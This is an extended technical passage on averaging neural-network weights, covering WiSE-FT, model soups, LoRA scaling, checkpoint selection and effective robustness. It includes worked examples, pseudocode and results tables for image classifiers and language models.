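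The theory also implies that averaging sibling runs shouldn't help under another kind of shift, in which the inputs look similar but their relation to the label changes, because bias dominates the error there. Averaging did fail on ColoredMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which colour is correlated with the label during training and the correlation reverses at test time.

The decomposition is a limited explanation of WiSE-FT. It concerns squared error, while the published gains are mostly in accuracy. It also assumes that the averaged models come from the same procedure, but WiSE-FT averages a model from before fine-tuning with one from after. The extension to a fixed starting model shows how the average can beat both models, but nobody measures $b_0$, $b_1$ and $v$ for a real network in advance.

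### Two wrong models and a right average

The bias algebra suggests that models with different systematic errors are worth mixing. Lin and colleagues describe how this could work in a classifier. They distinguish invariant features, which go with the right label everywhere, from spurious features, which go with it only in the training data. For example, a classifier can tell dogs, cows and camels apart by body shape, which is invariant. In the training photographs, cows also stand on grass and camels have brown fur, so background and fur color are useful there too.

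Two models classify a photo of a brown dog on grass. One relies on shape and background, gives dog, cow and camel scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0, and answers "cow". The other relies on shape and fur, gives scores of 0.4, 0 and 0.6, and answers "camel". Averaging their scores gives 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the combined answer is "dog". Both models give the right answer some support, so its score stays at 0.4. The misleading features favor a different wrong answer in each model, so averaging halves those scores.

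Lin and colleagues quantify this. On shifted data, each spurious feature keeps its usual link with the label with probability 1 − p and otherwise takes the value typical of a class chosen at random. A model with two invariant and three spurious features then fails if all three spurious features point to the same wrong class, because they outnumber the invariant features three to two. It errs half the time if two point to one wrong class and the third points to the other wrong class. The resulting error rate is $5p^3/27$, or 13.5% at p = 0.9. Combining two such models with no features in common gives four invariant and six spurious features. A wrong class now needs four of the six spurious features to tie, and the error rate falls to 2.7%. In their simulations, the single models erred 13.4% of the time and the average erred 2.6% of the time.

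Results on real images support this explanation. Lin and colleagues sorted the test images for a smaller CLIP model by whether the starting, fine-tuned and averaged models classified them correctly. On the shifted test sets, the averaged model got a substantial number of images right that both parent models got wrong. Images that both parents got right and the average got wrong made up only about 0.5% of each set. On ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, the images that only the average got right outnumbered the total improvement, so the average did worse than the better parent on images where exactly one parent was right.

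A synthetic test comes closer to isolating the cause. It used digit images with 32 coloured patches, each of which matched the label perfectly in training but took a random colour with probability 0.7 at test time. Two separately trained networks scored 71.1% and 71.8%, and an ensemble of them scored 78.6%. When all 32 patches shared one colour, leaving a single spurious feature, the networks scored 37.4% and 37.6% and the ensemble gained nothing, scoring 37.4%. The test averaged outputs rather than weights because the networks had no pre-trained model in common. It therefore supports the explanation for ensembles, and applies to weight averaging only if the approximation above holds.

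The single-colour result also bears on the ColoredMNIST failure, from which Ramé and colleagues concluded that weight averaging can't handle a changed relation between inputs and labels. Lin and colleagues' results suggest a narrower conclusion, that averaging can't help when all the models rely on the same broken cue. Lin and colleagues argue that the gain comes from reducing bias, since their models train on unlimited data and have no noise to overfit. The disagreement is partly about definitions. If random choices in training decide which cues a run picks up, Ramé and colleagues' definition would count the difference between runs as variance.

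### Why averaged weights can beat the ensemble

Lin and colleagues also explain why averaging weights can work better than averaging outputs, which the ensemble approximation leaves open. Their simplified network has a feature layer and then a classifier layer. If both parents use a feature, adding their outputs counts it twice, but adding their weights doubles it in each layer and so counts it four times. Averaging weights therefore favours features that the parents share. This helps if the shared features are mostly reliable and hurts if they are mostly spurious. In a simulation where the parents shared four of their five invariant features and only one of their 20 spurious ones, averaged weights reached 99.9% accuracy and the ensemble 98.9%.

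Nobody has a list of the features a real network uses, so the test on CLIP is indirect. Averaging weights beat averaging outputs on the shifted versions of ImageNet, where the starting and fine-tuned models presumably share reliable features such as the shapes of objects. Weight averaging was no better on photographs of places, car models, textures and food, where training on ImageNet taught the fine-tuned model little that was relevant. Lin and colleagues call the claim about shared features a conjecture, which seems right, because other differences between the two groups of datasets could also explain the result.

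### Which parent wins a disagreement

Averaging helps only if the averaged model's prediction matches the correct parent's often enough when the two parents disagree. Wortsman and colleagues checked this with α = 0.5 for CLIP models in which fine-tuning had changed only the final layer. They counted one parent as overriding the other when the two disagreed and the averaged model's prediction matched that parent's. On ImageNet, the fine-tuned model overrode the starting model more often than the reverse. The starting model overrode the fine-tuned model more often on four of the five shifted datasets, all except ImageNet-V2, which was designed to resemble ImageNet closely.

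When two models are averaged, the one with the wider margin, the gap between its highest and second-highest raw scores, has more influence on the prediction. If one model scores two options at 3 and 0 and the other scores them at 1.0 and 1.5, the averages are 2 and 0.75, so the first model's choice wins. The fine-tuned model had wider margins on ImageNet, and the starting model had wider margins under distribution shift. The average could therefore follow whichever model suited the image, even though the averaging formula doesn't take the kind of image into account.

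This breaks down if one parent is confident whether or not it is right. In the example of the dog on the grass, suppose fine-tuning had tripled the scores of the model that answers "cow", from 0.4, 0.6 and 0 to 1.2, 1.8 and 0. That model's answer wouldn't change, but its average with the other model would become 0.8, 0.9 and 0.3, so the averaged model would also answer "cow". In this example, the average gives the wrong answer once the fine-tuned model's scores are more than doubled.

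Lin and colleagues found this kind of overconfidence in their fully fine-tuned CLIP model. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that an older network misclassified, its average confidence was above 70% while its accuracy was 37%. The starting model was well calibrated. To curb the overconfidence, they then fine-tuned with label smoothing, which moves a little of the target probability from the correct class to the others, and Mixup, which trains on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels. Averaging that model with the starting model raised mean accuracy over five shifted test sets from 63.0% to 64.9%.

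Is the gain due to calibration or just to a better fine-tuned model? The new model was indeed better on its own, at 56.6% against 53.8%. Three further results bear on the question:

- Flipping or rotating the training images, which did not reduce overconfidence, left the average at 63.1%. Changing their colours gave 63.4%, while Mixup alone gave 64.7%.
- Reducing the original fine-tuned model's share throughout the network gave 64.1% without any retraining. But they chose the best share separately for each shifted test set, which someone without labels for that data couldn't do.
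- Reducing its share in the last layer alone gave no improvement (63.0%).

So calibration probably accounts for a good part of the gain, though the experiments don't show exactly how much. The last result matters in practice because dividing the final layer's weights by a constant is the same as raising the temperature. If fine-tuning has inflated the weights in every layer, correcting only the last layer before averaging leaves the imbalance in the others.

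Lin and colleagues found that the fine-tuned model was overconfident, while Wortsman and colleagues found that the starting model was the more confident one under distribution shift. Their different setups may explain this apparent contradiction. Wortsman and colleagues tuned only the last layer and measured margins between raw scores, whereas Lin and colleagues tuned every layer and measured the probability of the top answer. Tuning every layer seems to make a fine-tuned model dominate the average where it shouldn't.

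### The condition that all three explanations need

All of this presupposes that the averaged network works at all. The property that guarantees it is linear mode connectivity, a term that Wortsman and colleagues take from earlier work by Frankle and others. Two networks have it if the error stays low all along the straight line between their weights, with no barrier of high loss in the middle. In terms of accuracy, the requirement is

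$$\text{Acc}(\theta_\alpha)\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\,\text{Acc}(\theta_0)+\alpha\,\text{Acc}(\theta_1)\quad\text{for every }\alpha$$

The right-hand side is a natural baseline because it can be reached without averaging weights, by choosing the fine-tuned model with probability α for each question and the starting model otherwise. Strictly, the original definition concerns parents of similar accuracy. Wortsman and colleagues found that their weight-averaged CLIP models met or exceeded this baseline at every α, on ImageNet and on all five shifted test sets.

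These explanations all fail without connectivity. The Taylor expansion holds only if the network changes smoothly between the parents. In the toy network, where one parent's weights are both 1 and the other's are both −1, $d^\top H d$ is 8, so the gap at an even split is −1, which cancels the entire output. In the decomposition by Ramé and colleagues, the locality term far outweighs the reduction in variance from averaging. And the averaged network can't combine features that each parent learned if it no longer computes them.

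Shared training history usually provides connectivity. According to Wortsman and colleagues, Neyshabur and others found it between two models fine-tuned from the same pre-trained network. But Ramé and colleagues found that averages could do worse than the individual models when the runs used extreme training settings or started with different classifiers. More varied runs reduce the covariance but also move the models apart, so their method uses a shared start and a mild range of settings. The barrier between two parent models is easy to measure by testing a few values of α.

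Connectivity is necessary for an average to beat both parents but doesn't guarantee it, since a flat path between the two models would satisfy the inequality and gain nothing. If the loss along the line from the starting model to the fine-tuned model is a smooth bowl, some mixture beats both parents exactly when the bottom of the bowl lies between them. A small step from either parent towards the other then lowers the loss. The bottom can be in different places for different test sets. If it is at α = 0.8 for photographs and α = 0.4 for sketches, a mixture in between can improve on both parents for both. Neyshabur and others similarly conjectured that interpolation might land nearer the centre of a low-loss region. Wortsman and colleagues leave the exact shape of that region as an open problem.

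### What remains unexplained in language models

Nearly all the evidence above comes from image classifiers, which give one answer per input. A language model chooses hundreds of tokens in a row, and each choice affects the later ones. Even if averaged weights matched the geometric mean exactly at every token, they wouldn't match it over whole answers. At each token, normalizing divides the geometric means of the parents' probabilities by their sum, which is 1 where the parents agree exactly and smaller where they don't. In the earlier example, with 25% against 0.01%, the sum is about 0.87. These divisions compound, so an answer with fifty such positions ends up about a thousand times as probable as the geometric mean of its probabilities under the two parents. The theory for classifiers doesn't establish whether answers that gain in this way are more often correct.

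In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2026) repeatedly found mixtures of a base model and its chat version that were more accurate than either. They state that they have no formal mathematical theory of why, but they suggest that instruction tuning pushes a model into a sharp minimum, where the loss rises steeply in all directions and the model is very confident. In their interpretation, the base model sits in a broader, flatter region, and averaging moves the weights back towards it because there is no loss barrier on the path between the two models.

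They don't measure the sharpness of either model, and the evidence for flatness as an explanation is mixed. Ramé and colleagues examined it for image classifiers using sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that seeks out flat regions directly. On their test images, SAM reached regions about as flat as weight averaging did but was less accurate. Across DomainBed, ordinary training scored 63.3%, SAM 64.5% and an average of checkpoints from one run 66.9%. Combining SAM with that averaging produced the flattest regions of all but scored 65.5%, worse than averaging alone. Ramé and colleagues attribute this to SAM's checkpoints being too similar, which fits the variance explanation better than the flatness one.

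The overconfidence that harms averages of image classifiers should matter for language models too. Hu and colleagues report that on a set of graduate-level science questions, mean confidence rose from around 40% in base models to over 90% in chat models. By Lin and colleagues' reasoning, an even mixture should lean towards the chat model, even where the chat model is wrong. Yet the mixtures still outperformed both parent models.

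Lin and colleagues' way of sorting test images would carry over to reasoning problems with little change. Someone with Pass@1 for each problem could check whether the averaged model solves problems that both parents almost always fail. If it solves many of them, that would suggest that the parents' mistakes cancel. If the gains came from problems that one parent already solved, the average would mostly be combining the two models' separate strengths.

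## Choosing the checkpoints and the mixing share

No theory predicts which mixture of two language models will work best, or whether any will beat both parents, so the way to find out is to test several.

### The procedure

```
save the starting weights
fine-tune, saving checkpoints along the way
pick a fine-tuned model and a partner for it
check that the two are compatible

for α in 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 1:
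    for each weight tensor:
        merged = (1 − α) × partner + α × fine-tuned
    score the merged model on held-out data

choose α from these scores
test the chosen mixture and both parents on fresh data
```

A tensor here is one named block of weights, such as the matrix of a single layer, and the inner loop pairs blocks with the same name.

An eight-billion-weight model takes 16 GB at two bytes per weight, so saving several checkpoints per epoch is usually practical. The early checkpoints are the most useful. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, Pass@256 was already at its highest after the first epoch, so the most diverse checkpoint may come from partway through that epoch.

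Compatible checkpoints have the same architecture and a common ancestor. Model names are poor evidence of ancestry, because developers often train a new version from scratch but keep the old family name. Testing an even mixture quickly shows whether two language models are related, because a mixture of unrelated ones produces gibberish.

The vocabulary needs its own check. A language model stores one row of weights for each token, so if fine-tuning added tokens, the starting model has no matching rows. The simplest fix is to keep the added rows unchanged. A reordered vocabulary is more dangerous because the weight matrices still have the same shape, so the merge runs without an error but averages the weights of unrelated tokens.

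Prompt formats can differ even when the vocabulary is the same. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Google's Gemma 3 base models end their output with one special token and the chat models with another. A mixture of the two might produce either, so the test software should stop at both. Formatting alone can also ruin a score. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on the Allen Institute for AI's open model family, describes short training runs on chat data in several formats. The model scored 49.43 on GSM8K after training without special chat tokens, 0 after training with them, and 46.02 after training with the same chat layout in ordinary text. The zero came mostly from the model putting the special tokens in its answers, which broke the software that extracts the results. If a mixture scores near zero, it's worth checking its raw output for formatting errors before blaming the averaging.

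Testing α = 0 and α = 1 catches bugs, because those two mixtures should reproduce the parents' own scores. If the scores at values in between fall below the straight line between the parents' scores, there is a barrier.

The held-out score should measure what matters in use, which is Pass@16 for a system that draws 16 answers and checks them with software. Small differences in score between neighbouring values of α mean little, because a score from 500 problems, with one answer each and a success rate near 50%, has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. Using the same problems for every mixture removes part of this noise from the comparisons, but a value in the middle of a broad range of α with high scores is still safer than an isolated peak.

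### The starting model or an early checkpoint

The starting model is the most convenient one to average with, since anyone who fine-tuned a public model can download the original again. Its mistakes are also the most likely to differ from those of the fine-tuned model, which helps under distribution shift. But it may be bad at the task. A base language model often ignores the requested answer format or keeps writing after the answer, and giving it a large share of the average can bring back these faults along with the diversity.

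An early checkpoint from the same fine-tuning run has learned the format and much of the task, but its answers are still varied. It is also closer to the final weights than the starting model is, so a barrier is less likely. These advantages make it a good choice to average with a reasoning model that people will sample many times. However, it has moved some way towards the fine-tuning data, so it probably restores less of the lost accuracy on unfamiliar inputs than the starting model does. It can also be used only if someone saved it during training.

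### Sibling fine-tunes

Many teams fine-tune the same model several times with different settings, keep the best result and delete the rest. In their work on model soups, Wortsman and colleagues average the siblings instead. A uniform soup averages all of them equally. This is simple, but one bad ingredient can spoil it, for example a model whose learning rate was so high that a barrier now separates it from the others. A greedy soup tests each ingredient first:

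```
sort the models from best to worst on held-out data
soup = [best model]
for each remaining model m:
    if score(average(soup + [m])) ≥ score(average(soup)):
        add m to soup
return average(soup)
```

Suppose four models score 80, 79, 78 and 77 on held-out data. A greedy soup starts with the first. Adding the second to the average raises the score to 81, so it stays. Adding the third lowers the score to 80.5, so the procedure leaves it out. Averaging the fourth with the first two raises the score to 81.2, so it stays, even though it was the weakest model by itself. A greedy soup can't score below the best single model on the held-out data, but it can on other data.

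The table lists the accuracy of several recipes on the 72 CLIP models from the first section. In the learned soups, gradient descent sets each model's share.

| Recipe | Five shifted test sets | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model on ImageNet | 47.83% | 80.38% |
| Second-best single model | 43.87% | 79.89% |
| Uniform soup | 51.45% | 79.97% |
| Greedy soup | 50.75% | 81.03% |
| Greedy soup, random order | 51.30% | 80.79% |
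| Learned soup, one share per model | 51.07% | 80.89% |
| Learned soup, shares vary by layer | 50.87% | 81.37% |

The top two single models differ by half a point on ImageNet but by four points under distribution shift, so choosing a single model by its ImageNet score is risky when unfamiliar images are expected. All the soups score above 50% on the shifted sets. The greedy soup is the best default when both ImageNet and shifted accuracy matter, because the layer-by-layer recipe gains only a third of a point on ImageNet and requires holding all 72 models in memory at once.

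Averaging helps more when the models fine-tuned from the same starting weights differ. Wortsman and colleagues measured the angle between the directions in which two fine-tuning runs moved the weights, and found that wider angles went with larger gains from averaging. Changing the learning rate, random seed or data augmentation between runs widened the angle. The gains shrink when the models are already very strong. For a much larger image model, the greedy soup raised ImageNet accuracy from 90.78% to 90.94% and accuracy on the shifted sets from 84.68% to 85.02%.

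The main drawback is the extra training. A team that has already run a search over settings has models to average, but someone with only one fine-tuned model has to train more, and each takes as much compute as the original run.

### A running average along one run

Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) takes an equal average of checkpoints from late in a single training run. An exponential moving average (EMA) gives more weight to recent ones. After each step t it updates a second copy of the weights,

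$$\bar\theta_t=\beta\,\bar\theta_{t-1}+(1-\beta)\,\theta_t$$

where β is slightly below 1. At β = 0.99, the weights from 100 steps ago count about 37% as much as the current ones, so the average covers roughly the last few hundred steps. Either method needs memory for only one more copy of the model and no extra training.

Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Soup*, compare this kind of averaging with averaging siblings. They study mid-training, a stage of specialised training between pre-training and fine-tuning, and assume that all the checkpoints lie in one bowl-shaped region of the loss. Let W be the loss that comes from random fluctuations within a run, and R the loss from whatever a run picks up and then carries to its end. For an average over N independent runs with K checkpoints from each, the expected loss above the bottom of the bowl is

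$$\text{displacement}+\frac{W}{N\,K_{\text{eff}}}+\frac{R}{N}$$

K_eff is usually at most K, because neighbouring checkpoints are similar and so cancel less noise than independent ones would. Suppose W is 4 and R is 2. Leaving out the displacement, a single checkpoint has an excess loss of 6. Averaging several checkpoints from one run with a K_eff of 2 lowers it to 4, and adding more checkpoints from that run cannot bring it below 2. Averaging one checkpoint from each of four runs gives 1.5, and averaging several from each of the four, again with a K_eff of 2 per run, gives 1.

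The method starts several runs from one checkpoint with different settings and drops any run whose training loss is more than 1% worse than the baseline's. It then averages the checkpoints with the lowest validation loss within each run, and averages the results across runs. On downstream tests, this beat the best average from one long run with the same total number of training tokens, and the advantage remained after supervised fine-tuning. The 1% rule is easy to apply when choosing which sibling models to average.

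The displacement term matters most for diversity. Like the bias of sibling runs, it includes any offset that all the runs share. Averaging the final weights of several runs does not remove this offset, and neither does a running average over the last part of one run. Diversity collapse is probably such an offset. If every run on the same data ends with narrow answers, neither average includes a model that gives varied ones. Both methods should therefore be better at smoothing out noise than at restoring variety, which is a reason to prefer the starting model or an early checkpoint when variety is the goal.

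Running averages can also help during training. *GTR-Turbo* (2025) trains a vision-language model by reinforcement learning and keeps a running merge of all its earlier checkpoints. The merged model was stronger and more stable than the current one on the Points24 task, so it served as a teacher for the rest of the training.

### How long to train the parents

Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, tested at Amazon Web Services whether to train each parent until its held-out loss is lowest before averaging. They fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8, 2 and 4 billion weights separately on five tasks (mathematics, code, instruction following, multilingual questions and safety) and merged the five specialists. They saved each specialist at eight points, from a quarter of its ideal training length to five times that length.

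Simple averaging worked best when the parent models were trained for only 0.25 to 0.75 times the ideal length. When they were trained for five times the ideal length, the merged model lost 14–23 percentage points on average over the four tasks scored for accuracy. The loss barrier between specialists rose steadily with training but stayed moderate.

By contrast, the merging method TIES did best with specialists trained for 1.5 to 5 times the ideal length, beating its own result at the ideal length by 2.5–8.7 points. TIES drops the smallest weight changes, and where specialists moved a weight in opposite directions, it keeps only the changes in the dominant direction. Kozodoi and colleagues hypothesize that overtraining adds many small, idiosyncratic changes, which TIES removes and simple averaging keeps. However, earlier work by Horoi and others, on different models, found that TIES also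 got worse with overtrained specialists.

The study is only indirect evidence for WiSE-FT. Its parents are specialists in different tasks, and averaging five of them equally shrinks each one's changes to a fifth of their size. All the specialists also trained at a constant learning rate, which may exaggerate the damage from overtraining. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the best single model makes the best parent. Anyone with saved checkpoints can test this by running the α sweep with two or three fine-tuned parents, including one saved before the held-out loss reached its minimum.

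### LoRA models

Many people fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a weight matrix $W_0$, LoRA trains two thin matrices A and B, and the fine-tuned matrix is $W_0+AB$. Averaging it with the starting model gives

$$(1-\alpha)W_0+\alpha(W_0+AB)=W_0+\alpha AB$$

There is no need to merge any files, because multiplying the LoRA addition by α gives exactly the same model, and changing α then means changing one number. The factor belongs on the product of A and B, since multiplying both matrices by α would scale the addition by α². LoRA software also usually has its own scaling setting, confusingly named alpha, and the mixing share multiplies whatever value that already has. If the setting was 32 during training, a mixing share of 0.5 means changing it to 16.

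The correct way to average two LoRA models is to average their products, $(1-\alpha)A_0B_0+\alpha A_1B_1$. Averaging the A matrices and the B matrices separately doesn't give this result. For example, if one model has A = 1 and B = 2 and the other has A = −1 and B = −2, both products are 2, but the separate averages are 0 and their product is 0. The safe method is to add each product to the original weights and then average the full matrices.

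Marincione, Crisostomi and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Improves Zero-Shot Generalization in Bioacoustic Foundation Models*, used the LoRA shortcut on NatureLM-audio, a LoRA fine-tune of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that identifies animals from recordings. When asked for only the common name or only the scientific name of a species, the model was right 60–80% of the time on two test sets, one of marine mammals and one of birds. When asked for both names in one prompt, it was right only 6% of the time on the marine mammals and 12% on the birds. Fine-tuning had damaged its ability to follow instructions slightly different from those in training.

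Lowering α from 1 to about 0.7 raised accuracy on the combined prompt to 45% for the marine mammals and 63% for the birds. Below 0.5, accuracy fell sharply because the model lost too much of what it had learned about animal sounds. But accuracy on the ordinary single-name prompts fell steadily as α decreased.

A harder test used 425 recordings of animals from 40 classes, none of which shared a taxonomic family with any animal in the training data. The prompt listed the 40 possible names. Averaging raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 0.09 to 0.28. Marincione and colleagues then examined a version with only two classes. Between α = 0.6 and α = 1, the model rarely confused the two animals but often gave an answer that wasn't on the list. These invalid answers disappeared as α fell, and the best result came at about 0.4. This suggests that the fine-tuned model could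 already tell the animals apart, and that averaging mainly restored its ability to answer from the list.

They conclude that α between 0.4 and 0.6 was a good balance. They chose the best values from the same test curves that show the gains, so the gains are probably somewhat overstated, but this bias is far too small to explain the jumps from 6% to 45% and from 12% to 63%.

### Choosing α

An even split is the usual default. If the parents are equally good and their errors are unrelated, the variance of the mixture's error is proportional to $\alpha^2+(1-\alpha)^2$, which is lowest at an even split. It is 0.50 there, 0.52 at α = 0.4 or 0.6, and 0.82 at α = 0.9, so a moderately wrong α barely increases the variance. This argument fails if one parent is much worse than the other, and in practice the best α also changes with model size. The sweep over α is meant to find such cases, and it can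 include values outside the range from 0 to 1.

The sweep should not use the shifted test set on which results will be reported, because the highest of eleven scores is partly luck. If all eleven mixtures had a true accuracy of 60% and made independent errors on 1,000 test examples, the best would on average appear about 2.5 points better than it was. The real effect is smaller because the mixtures make many of the same mistakes. The more serious problem is that a shifted test set is meant to represent conditions nobody has seen yet. Tuning α on sketches shows how well the method can do on sketches when labelled sketches are available, but the best α for blurred photographs or paintings may be different.

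Tuning on held-out data from the fine-tuning task is legitimate, but the fine-tuned model is at its best on that data, so the sweep tends to favour a high α even though a lower one may be better elsewhere. One remedy is to choose the smallest α whose score is within the noise of the best score. For example, if held-out accuracy is 85.6% at α = 0.6, 86.0% at 0.7, 86.2% at 0.8 and 86.1% at 0.9, and differences under 0.3 points aren't meaningful, the sensible choice is 0.7. If labelled data from some kind of shift is available, another option is to tune on one kind of shift and test on a different one. With neither held-out nor shifted data, 0.5 is a reasonable choice.

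### A separate share for each tensor

A single α mixes every layer in the same proportion, but some layers may need more of the fine-tuned model than others. The most extreme way to vary the share by layer is to restore selected layers completely. *AlphaWiSE* (Jain, Hu and colleagues, 2026) learns a separate share for each weight tensor while keeping both parent models fixed. Every share starts at 0.5, and gradient descent adjusts the shares to lower the loss on a small set of examples.

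The test used a model that matches sounds, images and text and had learned different classes of sound in eight phases. One parent model came from ordinary fine-tuning through each phase, and the other from a training method designed to limit forgetting, such as elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which penalises changes to weights that mattered in earlier phases. The table gives results for the EWC pairing. Recall is the fraction of sound clips for which the top-ranked text was correct, and loss is the training loss in the final phase.

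| Mixing shares | Number of shares | Recall | Fitting loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC parent alone | – | 0.290 | 0.69 |
| Fixed α = 0.5 | – | 0.227 | 3.66 |
| One learned share | 1 | 0.233 | 3.49 |
| One per type of tensor | 6 | 0.231 | 3.11 |
| One per layer | 40 | 0.308 | 0.89 |
| One per tensor | 499 | 0.304 | 0.93 |
| One per individual weight | 182 million | 0.301 | 0.49 |

A separate share for each tensor worked far better than a single share, but this pair of parents is unusual. The even mixture had five times the loss of the EWC parent, so there was a high loss barrier between the two models, and the best single share was α = 0, which means no averaging. Varying the shares by layer let the mixture avoid the barrier. Fitting 182 million shares on at most 1,680 examples gave the lowest loss but not the best recall, a sign of overfitting. Forty shares did about as well as 499.

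Learning the shares helped less when the parents already averaged well. With a partner trained by another method for limiting forgetting, recall was 0.230 for the even mixture and 0.240 with one share per tensor, barely above the better parent's 0.238. Across all pairings and retrieval directions, the learned shares beat the even mixture on 25 of 36 measures and the better parent on 13 of 18. For matching images to text in the EWC pairing, a single share was slightly better than one per tensor.

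Neither parent here was the starting model, so it's uncertain how far the results carry over to WiSE-FT. The fitting examples also came from both earlier and current phases, so the loss rewarded remembering old material. Fitting the shares on fine-tuning data alone would probably push them towards the fine-tuned model and lose the robustness that averaging was meant to restore. A single α is the better starting point, and separate shares are worth trying if the sweep reveals a barrier and there are examples of both the new task and the old abilities.

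### Averaging in released models

Developers of released models average weights at several stages of training, and mostly for purposes other than diversity.

Developers most often average checkpoints to smooth out noise at the end of a long training run. The base model in the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) is an average of the last six pre-training checkpoints, with more weight on the recent ones. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* report (2026) describes averages over a sliding window of recent checkpoints, which scored 2–4 points higher than the corresponding single checkpoints across 12 benchmarks. The averages also let the developers estimate how good the model would be after the learning rate had decayed, without running the decay each time.

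Other teams combine separate runs. The developers of the 32-billion-parameter *Olmo 3* averaged two mid-training runs with different random seeds. The merged model scored 2.9 and 1.6 points higher on mathematics than the two runs, and nearly a point higher on multiple-choice science questions. Early experiments with the seven-billion-parameter version showed no similar gain, so that model comes from a single run. The developers then trained the larger model to handle longer text and averaged the last three checkpoints from that stage. For *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, 2024), Google averaged models from post-training runs with different settings to improve overall performance. Gemma 3's reinforcement learning phase builds on two published methods that average weights, one for the chat models and one for the reward models that score their answers.

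To combine skills, Cohere had separate teams train experts in different areas, then averaged the experts' weights into one model (*Command A*, 2025). It also merged checkpoints from the same run to reduce noise, and final checkpoints from runs with different seeds to reduce overfitting. The developers warn that merging experts can make the model worse at handling long texts, because the experts usually train on short ones.

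Hugging Face's *SmolLM3* (2025), a three-billion-weight model, is the most similar of these to WiSE-FT. After post-training, it was worse at handling long documents, and the developers traced most of the problem to a mid-training stage focused on reasoning. They made a soup of the post-trained checkpoints and averaged it with an earlier mid-training checkpoint that was still good at long documents. A share of 0.9 for the soup and 0.1 for the earlier checkpoint worked best and brought the long-document score back to the base model's level on texts of up to 128,000 tokens. An even split is therefore not always right, and a small share of an earlier model can restore a lost ability.

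Averaging isn't always worthwhile. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) compared 22 merged checkpoints with the single checkpoint its developers had already selected. The best merge was an equal average of 13 checkpoints from the end of training, but its advantages came with trade-offs, and the developers kept the unmerged checkpoint as their main base model.

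## Accuracy under distribution shift

Fine-tuned models need to be tested on at least two kinds of data. The first comes from the same source as the fine-tuning examples, and Wortsman and colleagues call it the reference distribution. The second differs from those examples in ways that users' data might. Averaging is worthwhile if it raises accuracy on the shifted data without lowering it much on the reference data.

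### Effective robustness

A model that does better on reference data usually does better on shifted data too, so a higher shifted score doesn't by itself mean that a training method makes models more robust. Taori and others found a way to separate the two effects. Among image classifiers trained only on ImageNet, accuracy on ImageNet predicts accuracy on a shifted set closely. Effective robustness is whatever accuracy a model has beyond that prediction:

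$$\rho(f)=\text{Acc}_{\text{shift}}(f)-\beta\big(\text{Acc}_{\text{ref}}(f)\big)$$

Here f is the model, and the curve β maps accuracy on the reference distribution to expected accuracy under shift. The curve is close to a straight line when both accuracies are on a log-odds scale (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers).

Suppose that for ordinary models the odds of a right answer on the shifted set are always 3/7 of the odds on the reference set. A model with 70% reference accuracy has odds of 7 to 3, so its expected odds under shift are 1 to 1, or 50%. A model with 90% has odds of 9 to 1, and its expected shifted accuracy is 79%. Four invented models show how the measure behaves:

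| Model | Reference | Shifted | Expected | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70% | 62% | 50% | +12 |
| Fine-tuned model | 90% | 76% | 79% | −3 |
| Average of the two | 90% | 85% | 79% | +6 |
| Small, weak model | 40% | 38% | 22% | +16 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy under distribution shift by 14 points, so the fine-tuned model is a better choice than the starting model. However, the fine-tuned model lost all of the starting model's effective robustness, some of which averaging could recover. The weak model has the highest effective robustness but is the least useful of the four. Effective robustness is therefore good for comparing methods, but plain accuracy is a better guide to which model to deploy.

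The measure also needs a large set of baseline models. Researchers have one for ImageNet, but a company with its own task usually doesn't. A simple substitute is to plot reference accuracy against shifted accuracy for the starting model, the fine-tuned model and several mixtures. Mixtures above the straight line between the starting and fine-tuned models do better than picking one of those two models at random for each input.

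The shifted data should come from the real world where possible. Shifts can be synthetic, such as added blur or noise, or natural, such as a different photographer, region or style. Wortsman and colleagues concentrated on natural shifts because these represent the real world better, at least when nobody is attacking the model. They also note that methods designed for synthetic shifts usually don't help with many natural ones.

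### WiSE-FT on ImageNet

In their main experiments, they fine-tuned the largest CLIP model, ViT-L/14 with 336-pixel images, on ImageNet. They did this both end to end, which changes every weight of the image encoder and the classifier, and in the last layer only. They then averaged each tuned model with the original and tested all the models on ImageNet and five shifted sets. These are the V2, R, Sketch and A sets described earlier, and ObjectNet, which has photographs of objects in varied scenes and shares 113 classes with ImageNet.

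| Test set | Starting model | Last layer tuned | Tuned end to end | Last layer, α = 0.5 | End to end, α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 85.2 | 86.2 | 83.7 | 86.8 |
| V2 | 70.5 | 75.8 | 76.8 | 76.3 | 79.5 |
| R | 89.0 | 85.3 | 79.8 | 89.6 | 89.4 |
| Sketch | 60.9 | 58.7 | 57.9 | 63.0 | 64.7 |
| ObjectNet | 68.5 | 67.2 | 63.3 | 70.7 | 71.1 |
| A | 77.6 | 76.1 | 65.4 | 79.7 | 79.9 |
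| Mean of five shifts | 73.3 | 72.6 | 68.6 | 75.9 | 76.9 |

Before averaging, last-layer tuning is one point less accurate than end-to-end tuning on ImageNet but four points more accurate under shift, mostly because end-to-end tuning lowers accuracy so much on ImageNet-A. After averaging, the end-to-end mixture is more accurate both on ImageNet and on the mean of the shifted sets. So it's a mistake to reject a fine-tuned model for poor robustness before trying to average it.

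Varying α for the end-to-end model gives the following curve:

| α | ImageNet | Mean of five shifts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6 | 73.3 |
| 0.1 | 80.4 | 75.5 |
| 0.2 | 83.2 | 76.7 |
| 0.3 | 85.1 | 77.3 |
| 0.4 | 86.2 | 77.3 |
| 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 |
| 0.6 | 87.1 | 76.0 |
| 0.7 | 87.1 | 74.9 |
| 0.8 | 86.9 | 73.3 |
| 0.9 | 86.7 | 71.2 |
| 1 | 86.2 | 68.6 |

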